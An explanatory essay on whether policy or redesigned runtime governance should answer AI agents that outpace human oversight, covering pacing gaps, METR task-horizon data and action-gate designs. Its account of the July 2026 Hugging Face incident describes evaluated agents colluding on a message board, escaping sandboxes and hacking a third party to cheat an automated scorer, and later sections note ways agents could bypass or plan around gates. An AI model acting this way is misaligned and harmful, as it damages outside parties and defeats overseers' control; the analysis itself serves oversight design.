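# Better policy or redesigned governance: how to respond when AI systems outpace oversight

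## How AI systems outpace the people who oversee them

AI agents are AI systems that choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies already let them write software, look for security flaws and carry out parts of AI research. The agents act faster than a person can check them, and the models behind them improve faster than legislatures write rules. Governments and AI companies therefore have to choose between writing better policy and rebuilding oversight so that it runs as fast as the AI.

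Oversight means watching what a system does, judging it, and being able to stop or correct it. An article in the National Law Review points out that most current frameworks for governing AI rest on the premise that a human can do all of this. If an AI agent pays a firm's invoices with a human in the loop, each payment waits until a clerk approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent sends the payments by itself while the clerk watches and can intervene. A runtime control, unlike a test before release or an audit afterwards, is a check that works while the system is running, such as software that blocks any payment above a set sum.

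In this debate, "policy" means rules that people write and enforce about what a developer must test, when somebody has to sign off, and who is responsible for harm. "Governance redesign" means changing how AI systems are checked, chiefly by having automated runtime controls do some of the monitoring and stopping. The two overlap, since a statute can require a runtime control. The disagreement is mostly about which to rely on more.

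### The lawmaking, review and testing gaps

People who call AI "too fast" for oversight can mean quite different things by it.

Some people who say AI outpaces oversight mean the lawmaking gap, the delay of months or years between a change in AI and the rules that address it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out nineteen months after the proposal.

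Others mean the review gap, the difference between how fast a system acts and how fast a person can check its actions. This gap is measured in seconds and minutes. In July 2026, AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face for about four and a half days, and the company later recovered 17,613 separate actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. That averages one action every 22 seconds. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than seven working weeks. Much of that time would be spent on failed actions, which made up most of the total (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

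Developers build new models faster than anyone can evaluate them, and this testing gap leaves evaluators weeks or months behind. Measurements from 2026 show that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every four months. The best-known set of test tasks no longer has tasks long enough to measure these models.

These gaps are worth distinguishing because closing one can leave the others open. Even a perfect AI statute would not give the clerk more time for each payment, and a runtime control that blocks bad payments within milliseconds does not help its owner predict what next month's model will be able to do.

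### The pacing problem

Only the gap between technology and lawmaking has been studied for long. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma behind it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma concerns knowledge and the difficulty of change more than speed, since even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would not know early on which law to pass.

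*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, made speed the central issue. Marchant argued that lawmakers had written many legal frameworks as though technology stood still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower at adjusting them. If he was right about the institutions, the gap would widen even if technology advanced at a constant pace.

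Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, applied the argument to AI in a 2023 essay for Brookings. He named it after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who tells Alice that she must run as hard as she can just to stay in place. As evidence, he noted that OpenAI released GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT. He argued that existing American regulation copied Frederick Taylor's factory management, in which managers fix one correct method and enforce it, and that this worked largely because industrial innovation was slow. He thought self-regulation had already failed with online platforms, and instead wanted an agency focused on AI that could adapt its rules the way software companies adapt their products.

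An agency of this kind would be quicker but still staffed by people. It could shorten the lawmaking gap considerably without helping a person who has 22 seconds to judge an agent's last action.

### The task-horizon trend

Claims about the pace of AI rely heavily on one chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Researchers measure how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives its chance of success at each task length, measured by the time people take. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, which was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

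The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not the time the model takes. The model is not reliable on tasks at the horizon, where it fails half the time.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The newer figure of four months appears in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year, compared with about 3.3 for doubling every seven months. The EU needed roughly three years for its AI Act. Nine four-month doublings in that time would multiply the horizon by about 500, though nobody knows whether the trend would last that long.

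METR has struggled to extend its test set fast enough to keep up with this. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. By September, its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR added much longer tasks in November, but its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were still getting harder to measure.

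Part of the trouble is probably the method. To learn that a task takes a person a week, someone has to spend a week on it, and a good estimate requires several people to do so. Testing therefore takes more labour as the horizon grows. AI has not yet taken over this work. Newsroom America notes that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

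Other kinds of evaluation are slow too. METR staff worked inside the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and unreleased results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With a doubling time of four months, eleven weeks is more than half a doubling, so the models had improved noticeably before the evaluators finished. The estimate deserves caution because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR says the underlying index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

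On present evidence, the doubling time in METR's trend is safer to quote than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis also left one possible bias untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong.

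Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks favour clearly defined work over messy work, because a machine must be able to grade each task as right or wrong. According to Naam, data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work, and OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. METR's own November results partly support this, since models did worse on tasks that needed judgment than on coding.

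This is a serious objection to forecasts that AI will soon replace researchers, but it is less reassuring for people in charge of oversight. Breaking into a computer system has a clear test of success, so it is much closer to the work where models have improved fastest than to the work where they lag.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or contact one another.

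Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the episode from inside OpenAI, partly with the help of AI. They found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. They reasoned that Hugging Face's servers might hold clues to how the scorer worked.

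The sequence below combines that investigation with OpenAI's August technical report and the timeline that Dubach relays from Hugging Face.

- 12 to 26 May: During training runs, agents began to leave notes for one another on an internal OpenAI service, and some reached the internet without permission. Around the end of this period an internal team noticed both.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
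- 4 to 7 July: Heavy agent activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI's responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it, took it down and tightened access. The company resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- 8 July: OpenAI launched new ExploitGym experiments. By the evening agents had a new message board, and more than 50 joined it within a few hours.
- 9 July, 02:28 UTC: The agents took the first action that Hugging Face later recovered.
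- 11 July: The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. This was a Saturday.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut off their access. They had been inside its systems for about two and a half days.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it.
- 19 July: An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, where agents were still gaining access, led staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.
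- 20 July: OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and concluded that its agents were probably responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its part in public.

OpenAI's staff thus saw fragments first, in May and June, but Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems and to end it, largely by using its own AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a language model that sorts security alerts, and correlating those signals exposed the intrusion. The company then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a task that would usually take days. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

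The incident mainly shows that AI agents can act faster than people can review what they do. Ten days passed between the first recovered action and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs. In that time, the agents produced more messages and actions than any security team could have read.

Speed is only part of the explanation. The alert of 27 June reached people who had the authority to stop the run, three weeks before OpenAI did stop one. They looked at the alert and let the run continue. An essay in War on the Rocks describes this as a detection lag, because the agents' communication was visible inside OpenAI from May but nobody grasped its significance until July. A faster alarm would not have helped on 27 June, but a responder who understood what the message board meant might have. A standing rule of the kind Dubach proposes might also have helped, by stopping any run that crosses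 a security boundary even if the behaviour looks scientifically interesting. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The incident also shows the testing gap, since it happened during a test. OpenAI had built the environment around its understanding of the threat at the time, and the models turned out to be more capable than it had assumed. The benchmark was also a poor fit. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

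The lawmaking gap shows more in what followed the July events than in the events themselves. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, almost four months after the disclosure, under the state's existing public nuisance law.

One evaluation with reduced safeguards is not enough to show how often agents will behave like this, but it was not the only such case. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs after the incident and called for safeguards that operate as fast as the agents. But it also accepted that developers may at times have to slow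 the growth of capabilities until safeguards catch up.

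## The argument that oversight must run at machine speed

People who want to redesign governance usually start from the review gap. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents act within seconds or less.
2. Some of the harm they can do is complete before a person could notice it, judge it and step in.
3. Periodic audits and committee reviews find this harm only afterwards.
4. Slowing every action to human speed would remove the reason for using agents.
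5. So the check on an agent must be automated and in line with the action, meaning that the action cannot take effect until it has passed the check.

Legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) state the premises most carefully in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that people can hardly oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several agents interact. Two standard emergency tools may fail too. A kill switch responds to events specified in advance, but an agent in a new situation may do harm in a way nobody foresaw. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier safe state, may be impossible after an irreversible action. Close oversight is also expensive, and it makes an agent less useful because part of its value is that it works by itself.

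Waiting for people can greatly slow an AI system's work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80 per cent of the time, waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the same work would take a fifth of the time. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, who warned the UN Security Council that AI could "move so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening".

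The 80 per cent covers every kind of waiting, including waiting for instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at why Claude stops on its own in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude stopped to get approval for an action in 11 per cent of cases, and to offer the user a choice of approaches in 35 per cent. These figures and the 80 per cent come from different data, but they suggest that safety checks cause only part of the delay.

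### Chandel's "autonomic governance"

Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked at Coinbase and Twilio, argues from experience in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (*Communications of the ACM*). His team ran a messaging platform that sent two million confirmations, regulatory notices and alerts per second across 47 markets. Each new algorithm went through weeks of legal and compliance review, and European requirements once halted the operation for several weeks. He proposed "autonomic governance", modelled on Kubernetes, which restarts failed services automatically. Software inside the system would interpret and enforce changing policies without human involvement, adjust its strategy as risks change, and correct violations before the harm spreads.

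A critic in the comments called this reckless. The critic wrote that governance requires a separation of powers, and that a system that governs itself is like a corporation that writes and enforces its own laws. The critic also argued that legal and ethical rules need interpretation, and that restarting a crashed service has little in common with refusing somebody medical coverage. The critic considered the proposal a disguised form of deregulation because it moves power from regulators to the people who maintain the code.

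Chandel answered that he meant for people to set the rules and machines to apply them, not for AI to govern itself. He had in mind routine compliance work such as fraud detection and transaction monitoring. For high-stakes decisions in areas such as criminal justice and medical coverage, he wrote, the system may only halt and pass the case to a person.

This answers much of the criticism, but it gives up the part of the original proposal in which software would interpret changing policies by itself, rather than only apply rules that people have set. The narrower version also needs a reliable way to recognise a high-stakes case within milliseconds, which Chandel does not explain. His main complaint is about a different delay, the weeks of review before each new algorithm goes live. That delay costs his company money, but the algorithm is not yet running and so cannot cause harm at machine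 speed.

### "Temporal parity" and the trade press

In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) turn the argument into a design principle, "temporal parity", which requires enforcement to run at the same speed as the AI it governs. If an agent can act within milliseconds, the decision to allow or block the action must also come within milliseconds. Their proposed system would sit between a company's AI and its data and decide on standard requests in under a tenth of a second. They argue that better policies, more committees and larger compliance budgets cannot resolve the mismatch between human and machine speed.

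Their own design departs from parity in ambiguous cases by pausing the action for human review. They also estimate how quickly it would have dealt with three real problems. The estimate is under one second for an agent at Meta whose unsolicited advice led to engineers gaining access they should not have had. It is under five minutes for an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used AI tool through which attackers stole passwords for hours, and under 30 minutes for employees who put company data into unapproved AI services. An alert security team can sometimes act within five or 30 minutes, so the last two examples show the value of automatic detection more than a need for machine-speed decisions.

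Trade articles make the case more bluntly. Stephen Catanzano, in TechTarget's *Building governance for machine speed*, writes that slowing AI to match human oversight "defeats the purpose entirely". He considers periodic review of agents "essentially no review at all", since an agent might make millions of decisions before the next quarterly audit. Emre Kazim, in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), points to flash crashes in financial markets and runaway advertising spending, which spread before anyone realised something was wrong. He argues that human review can at best explain such failures afterwards. Both still want people involved, with Catanzano proposing to pause unusual actions for human review and Kazim proposing that people set the rules and thresholds while a separate AI does the monitoring.

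Some of these writers have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, and in his article he advises companies to invest in "AI-native governance tooling". Catanzano works for the research firm Omdia, whose analysts have business relationships with technology vendors, according to a note under his article.

The evidence that such systems work is also thin. Chandel reports that his systems have processed billions in value more reliably than manual review did, but he gives no data. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi have not built a prototype. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), which makes a related proposal, presents no implementation or experimental results. These works give reasons to want a faster check, but they do not show that one would catch the right actions.

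### Where the 27 and 22 seconds come from

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi call human intervention in a modern attack "an architectural impossibility". They base this on two figures from security companies, one for an intruder who moved through a network in 27 seconds and one for criminals who hand over access in 22 seconds. Both figures are real, but neither measures how quickly an AI agent does harm.

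The 27 seconds are a "breakout time", which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and 27 seconds was the fastest case CrowdStrike had ever observed. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe it as AI-enabled. In its announcement, CrowdStrike links the general increase in speed to AI but does not say that AI carried out the 27-second breakout.

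The 22-second figure comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the annual report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell so far because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. The second group can then start immediately, though it may wait.

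Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds two details that make the figure less dramatic. Hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of the 2025 investigations. In one of them, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, which would have given defenders who took the first alert seriously time to respond. The group then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware.

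Google's publications differ in how strongly they present the number. Google Cloud (2026) warns public-sector customers that the 22-second hand-off makes human-speed triage obsolete, while Mandiant's executive edition says only that a hand-off "sometimes occurs in less than 30 seconds". Google and CrowdStrike both sell security services.

The same research includes longer timescales that proponents of machine-speed oversight tend to leave out. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, or how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone detected them, was 14 days. He adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. If nobody notices an intruder for two weeks, the victim's main problem is detection, and an alarm within an hour would be a great improvement.

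The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because AI agents carried it out. But it lasted for days, so people had time to stop the agents once they understood what was happening.

### A payment and a data leak

How soon an action's effect becomes final matters more than how fast the agent acts. A person can prevent the harm if they have time to notice the action, judge it and step in before the effect becomes final. Companies can often give people more time by delaying the action.

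Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's invoices, making 1,000 payments a day, each in a fraction of a second. Money that reaches a fraudster may be gone for good. The firm can have its software hold every payment to a new recipient for an hour so that a clerk can check it. If 20 payments a day go to new recipients and each check takes three minutes, the clerk's checks take one hour a day. Few suppliers mind an hour's delay, and the other 980 payments go out immediately.

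The advocates are right that some automated control must act before the money leaves. But that control can be a simple rule that holds payments based on the recipient, and a person can still decide whether to release them. Chandel's fraud system already works partly like this, since it quarantines suspicious transactions. The arrangement works only if the rule holds few payments. If it held 500 a day, checking them at three minutes each would take 25 hours.

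An agent can keep working on other things while one of its actions awaits approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes controls that trace which of the agent's planned steps depend on that action, so that only those steps wait. This weakens Catanzano's claim that human-speed oversight defeats the purpose of AI, because a company can slow down a few actions without slowing down all of them.

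A data leak is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent with access to customer records sends them to an outside server. The firm can demand that the recipient delete the copy, but it cannot be sure there are no others. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike describes, data began to leave within four minutes of the first access. Holding all outgoing traffic for an hour would protect the records, but it would make an agent that exchanges data with outside services all day almost useless. The firm needs something that can tell a harmful transfer from a harmless one as it happens. A person cannot do that hundreds of times a minute, so the machine-speed argument holds in this case.

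Even here, the firm could instead deny the agent access to the records or to outside servers from the start, so that nobody has to make a fast decision. But the agent could then do less, and barriers can fail, as OpenAI's sandboxes did.

A check therefore has to run at the agent's speed only when nobody can delay the action, undo it or reliably prevent it beforehand. Anthropic's study gives a rough idea of how common such actions are. The company had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At one minute each, a reviewer would need more than three working weeks to check those roughly 8,000 actions, compared with about eight years for the whole sample. The study also found that 73 per cent of the actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, so many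 customers evidently found agents worth using even with people still involved.

The 0.8 per cent figure is probably too reassuring. It comes from a company that sells the underlying models, it dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent). Most importantly, Anthropic could only examine each action in isolation. An agent may cause a leak through several steps that each look harmless, or issue 10,000 wrong refunds that are individually reversible but too numerous for staff to reverse in an afternoon.

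### Who enforces the law at the moment of action

When people are too slow to review each action, regulation can still require automated checks, as financial regulators already do for automated trading. A legislature could likewise require companies to hold certain payments or screen outgoing data. The machine-speed argument is about what kind of check works, not whether companies install it voluntarily or because the law requires it. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi partly accept this, since they present their system as a complement to existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act.

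Advocates reasonably reply that if a law only describes duties, nobody enforces them at the moment an agent acts. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes this point about AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, and about the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. AIUC-1 tells companies to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but neither document explains how software should do so while an agent is running, so an engineer still has to turn the written requirement into a decision about each action.

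Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar weakness in the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the companies that use it, but the Act does not clearly oblige those companies to put the specified measures in place. It also assumes that people can follow what an agent does in real time and halt it safely, yet a company with a stop button could still lose its customer records before anyone pressed it.

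*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) offers a useful test for such rules. If an organisation claims human oversight, somebody should be able to intervene before the relevant consequence occurs. Holding a payment for an hour passes this test, but a quarterly audit does not. A legislature could write the test into law without naming a particular technology, so the lag in lawmaking would do less damage.

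*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the law itself part of the automated check. A register would tie each agent to a legally responsible person, and software would apply the relevant contracts and legislation before each act. If a government's AI agent were about to take a decision that a statute reserves for an official, the software would stop it and send the case to a named officer. The proposal has elements of both better policy and redesigned governance. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. People would also have the difficult job of deciding in advance which acts an agent may perform alone and writing those rules precisely enough for software to apply.

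## How machine-speed oversight works

Most designs for machine-speed oversight place the in-line check in an action gate, which is software that stands between an AI agent and its tools. Microsoft and Cisco both offer one, according to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. American and allied cybersecurity agencies also recommend checking every action an agent takes, rather than only checking the agent when it starts up.

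A language model by itself only produces text. To send an email or pay an invoice, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software then carries out the request. It is convenient to check the request before the software runs it, because the request is explicit and nothing has happened yet.

### One email from proposal to record

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) traces a single action through a gate built by Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI. In the example, a firm's AI support agent tries to email a summary to an outside business.

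1. Before the agent acts, software running beside it obtains a digital credential that proves which agent it is. The credential depends on facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it runs, and it expires within minutes.
2. The agent's model chooses the email tool and writes the recipient, subject and text.
3. The agent sends the proposed email to the gate over a connection that carries its credential.
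4. The gate looks for "send email" in a list of actions that the firm has defined. If the action is missing, the gate refuses it and notes what the agent attempted, so that a person can decide whether to add it to the list.
5. If the action is on the list, the gate compares the details of the email with the firm's rules. It also checks whether somebody has switched the agent off. It then permits or denies the email.
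6. The system records the decision in a ledger.

Aurite's gate can only permit or deny. The gate that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose could also escalate the email (pause it for human review) or modify it, for example by removing an account number and sending the rest. Before the gate acts, four classifiers (programs that sort or score what they read) would check the email at the same time for sensitive data, false statements, unusual behaviour and actions outside the agent's assigned job.

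The ledger matters because a firm may later have to prove to a customer or a court what its agent did. A ledger is tamper-evident if nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. Each entry in Aurite's ledger includes a hash of the entry before it, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Aurite's system also signs each entry with a secret key, and customers can export the ledger and verify it with separate software. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an insider who controls both the database and the keys could rewrite the ledger and sign it again. A customer who had kept an earlier export could prove the change afterward but not prevent it.

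In Aurite's system, the gate sends its decision back to the agent, which then proceeds or stops. This protects against misuse only if the agent cannot use the email tool without a permit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes voluntary compliance, where an agent could skip the gate, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through it. Even under enforced compliance, an agent that can write and run code might bypass the gate by contacting the email service directly. Firms have reason to take this risk seriously, because OpenAI's agents found ways out of their sandboxes before they attacked Hugging Face.

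People do most of their oversight work in advance. Somebody at the firm has to define the actions, write the rules and set the classifier score at which the gate holds an email. If the gate escalates a decision, somebody also has to be available to make it.

### Two permitted steps that add up to a violation

A support agent may have good reasons to read customer files and to send email, but if it reads a confidential file and then emails an outsider, it may be leaking the file.

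*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* deals with such sequences by making each rule a function of four things:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, P is its path (the steps it has completed so far), and s is the proposed action. Σ (sigma) is the state of the organisation, which covers relevant facts that no single agent's path contains, such as what other agents have read. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the rule.

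Ordinary access control is a simple case of this function. It ignores the path and the organisation's state, and returns 0 if the agent may use a tool and 1 if it may not. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never send customer data without approval", is not a case of this function, because it makes a bad action less likely but does not block one that the agent proposes anyway.

Suppose the firm labels its data from 0 for public to 10 for most sensitive. The paper's rule against data leaks returns 0 for any action that stays inside the firm. For an action that sends data outside, it returns the highest label on any data the agent has accessed so far, divided by 10.

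| Proposed action | What the agent has already read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer file labelled 8 | Nothing | 0 |
| Send an outside email | A public price list labelled 0 | 0 ÷ 10 = 0 |
| Send an outside email | The customer file labelled 8 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 |

Reading the file or sending an email scores 0 on its own, but reading the file and then sending an email scores 0.8. The check is fast because the software only needs to store the highest label so far, rather than reread the whole path each time. However, the rule is crude because it doesn't account for what the email contains, so a harmless thank-you note sent after reading the file would also score 0.8.

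The gate then combines the scores from all its rules into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If a second rule limits the agent to 100 steps and the agent has used 30, that rule returns 0.3. The combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86. The firm might let actions below 0.5 pass, pause those from 0.5 to 0.9 for human approval, and block anything higher, in which case the email would wait for approval.

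Under this formula, ten rules that each return a mild 0.1 combine to 0.65, so a person has to review an action that scores low on every rule. The paper acknowledges this effect and recommends that firms first run new rules in a mode that only logs what the gate would have done. The formula also assumes that violations of different rules are independent. Two rules triggered by the same sensitive file might each return 0.8 and combine to 0.96, which blocks the email even though the second rule adds no information.

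The firm has to specify what a human approval changes. When a person approves the email, the approval becomes another step in the path, and a rule that requires approval then returns 0. But the leak rule still returns 0.8 because the agent has read the file, so without a rule for approvals, the gate will keep sending the same email back for review.

A harder problem is that 0.8 is a ratio of two labels, and nobody has checked whether 80 per cent of such emails are leaks. To turn scores into real probabilities, a firm would need many recorded paths in which people had judged whether a violation occurred. The paper says too few such records exist yet and calls this its central open problem. Until somebody solves it, the thresholds reflect a manager's judgment about severity more than a measured risk.

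Managers also have to decide how much risk to accept overall. The paper proposes that a firm get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a fixed budget. The goal includes useful work because a gate could prevent all violations by blocking everything, which would make the agents useless. The paper leaves the firm to decide how large the budget should be and which tasks to stop when it runs out.

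The organisation's state matters when several agents work together. A bank may have one agent that advises on confidential deals, another that trades shares, and a rule against passing information between them. If the first agent reads about a deal and then gives the second a task, each has acted within its permissions, but together they may have broken the rule. A gate can catch this only if it keeps a shared record of both agents, and that record must keep up with them. Kyvvu, a company where two of the paper's authors work, is developing a gate whose shared record updates with a slight delay, and the paper acknowledges that the gate may miss violations when many agents act at once.

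The framework also assumes that agents do not plan around the gate. An agent that could see its own scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low. The March 2026 paper considers this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. The assumption looked weaker by July, when OpenAI's agents set out to cheat an automated scorer.

### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

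Most rule engines only check whether an agent may do something. Firms also have rules about what must happen afterwards, about exceptions, and about which rule takes precedence when two conflict. *Deontic Policies* (deontic logic is the logic of duties and permissions) presents AgenticRei, a system that can express all of these.

One of the paper's examples concerns an agent that makes payments for a financial firm.

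- Prohibition: the agent may not make a high-value payment by itself.
- Permission: the agent may make the payment if it presents an approval from the treasury office.
- Priority: the permission overrides the prohibition.
- Obligation: after the payment, the agent must report it to FinCEN, the US financial-crime agency, within 15 days.
- Dispensation: the agent need not file the report if the law exempts the recipient.

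If the agent proposes a high-value payment without approval, the software blocks it. The software also blocks the payment if the approval comes from another department, because the policy specifies which office must approve. If that office approves, the software permits the payment and records a duty to report it by a deadline. It blocks any action that no rule expressly permits.

Rules can also apply to whole categories. A hospital can prohibit agents from reading protected health information and separately record that genetic test results belong to that category. The prohibition then covers those results, and any type of record the hospital later adds, without anyone rewriting the rule. But if nobody classifies a new type of record, the prohibition will not cover it, and a broad permission elsewhere in the rules might let an agent read it.

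The paper also warns of what it calls authority creep. A firm starts with a pilot in which people confirm each decision. It then gradually relaxes the confirmations until the agent acts alone under supervision meant for the pilot, and nobody can say who decided this. If the limit on autonomous payments is part of the policy, raising it requires a change to the rules, and the software logs which version of the rules applied to each payment. A manager can still raise the limit too far, but an auditor can see the decision.

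The software can enforce prohibitions much better than obligations. It can withhold a payment, but it cannot make the agent file a report. It can only track the deadline and alert somebody if the agent misses it. Gates are therefore less suited to the many legal duties that require someone to act.

Writing such policies is also hard, because it takes expertise in both governance and formal logic, which the paper acknowledges few teams have. It suggests that a language model could translate ordinary policy documents into formal rules, with other software checking the result. People would still have to confirm that the formal rules keep the original meaning.

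### The five primitives

A perfect gate would still leave gaps in oversight, because it only covers the agents that use it. Oswal and Cadeddu list five questions that a governance system must answer and call the parts that answer them "primitives".

- Discovery: does the firm know that this agent exists?
- Identity: which agent is it, and can it prove that?
- Governance: may it take this action?
- Attestation: what happened, in a form that an outsider can check?
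- Supply chain: what is the agent made of, and has any of it changed?

They argue that none of these parts can replace another. If an employee starts an agent without telling anyone, that agent never contacts the gate, so the other four parts do nothing. Supply-chain attacks cause a different failure. An agent's model reads a short description of each tool to decide when to use it, so an attacker who alters that description can change the agent's behaviour without touching any code. The agent would still prove its identity and ask only for permitted actions, and the ledger would accurately record what it did.

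These examples give good reason to think that all five parts are necessary. Oswal and Cadeddu do not claim that the five are sufficient, and the list offers little help with doubtful cases. Aurite's gate has no equivalent of escalation. People can set the rules beforehand, switch an agent off or read the ledger afterwards, but the gate does not refer individual emails to them for a decision.

This kind of oversight puts a considerable burden on firms. Each action has to wait for a message to the gate, an evaluation and an entry in storage. Every agent needs extra software running alongside it to handle its identity, and this requirement has been Aurite's biggest obstacle in getting firms to adopt the system. The first agent a firm connects needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though later agents can reuse most of it. Burdens like these are one reason for proposals to make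 such rules binding only once compliance is cheap.

The gate also creates a point of failure. If it stops working, the firm must either let agents act without checks or stop them all. Oswal and Cadeddu choose to stop them, and *Runtime Governance* regards this as the only acceptable default where regulation requires the checks. A firm that depends on its agents would then lose them whenever the gate went down, so its staff would be under pressure to bypass it. For an agent with a few fixed actions and no outsiders to convince, Oswal and Cadeddu recommend simpler checks inside the agent's own program.

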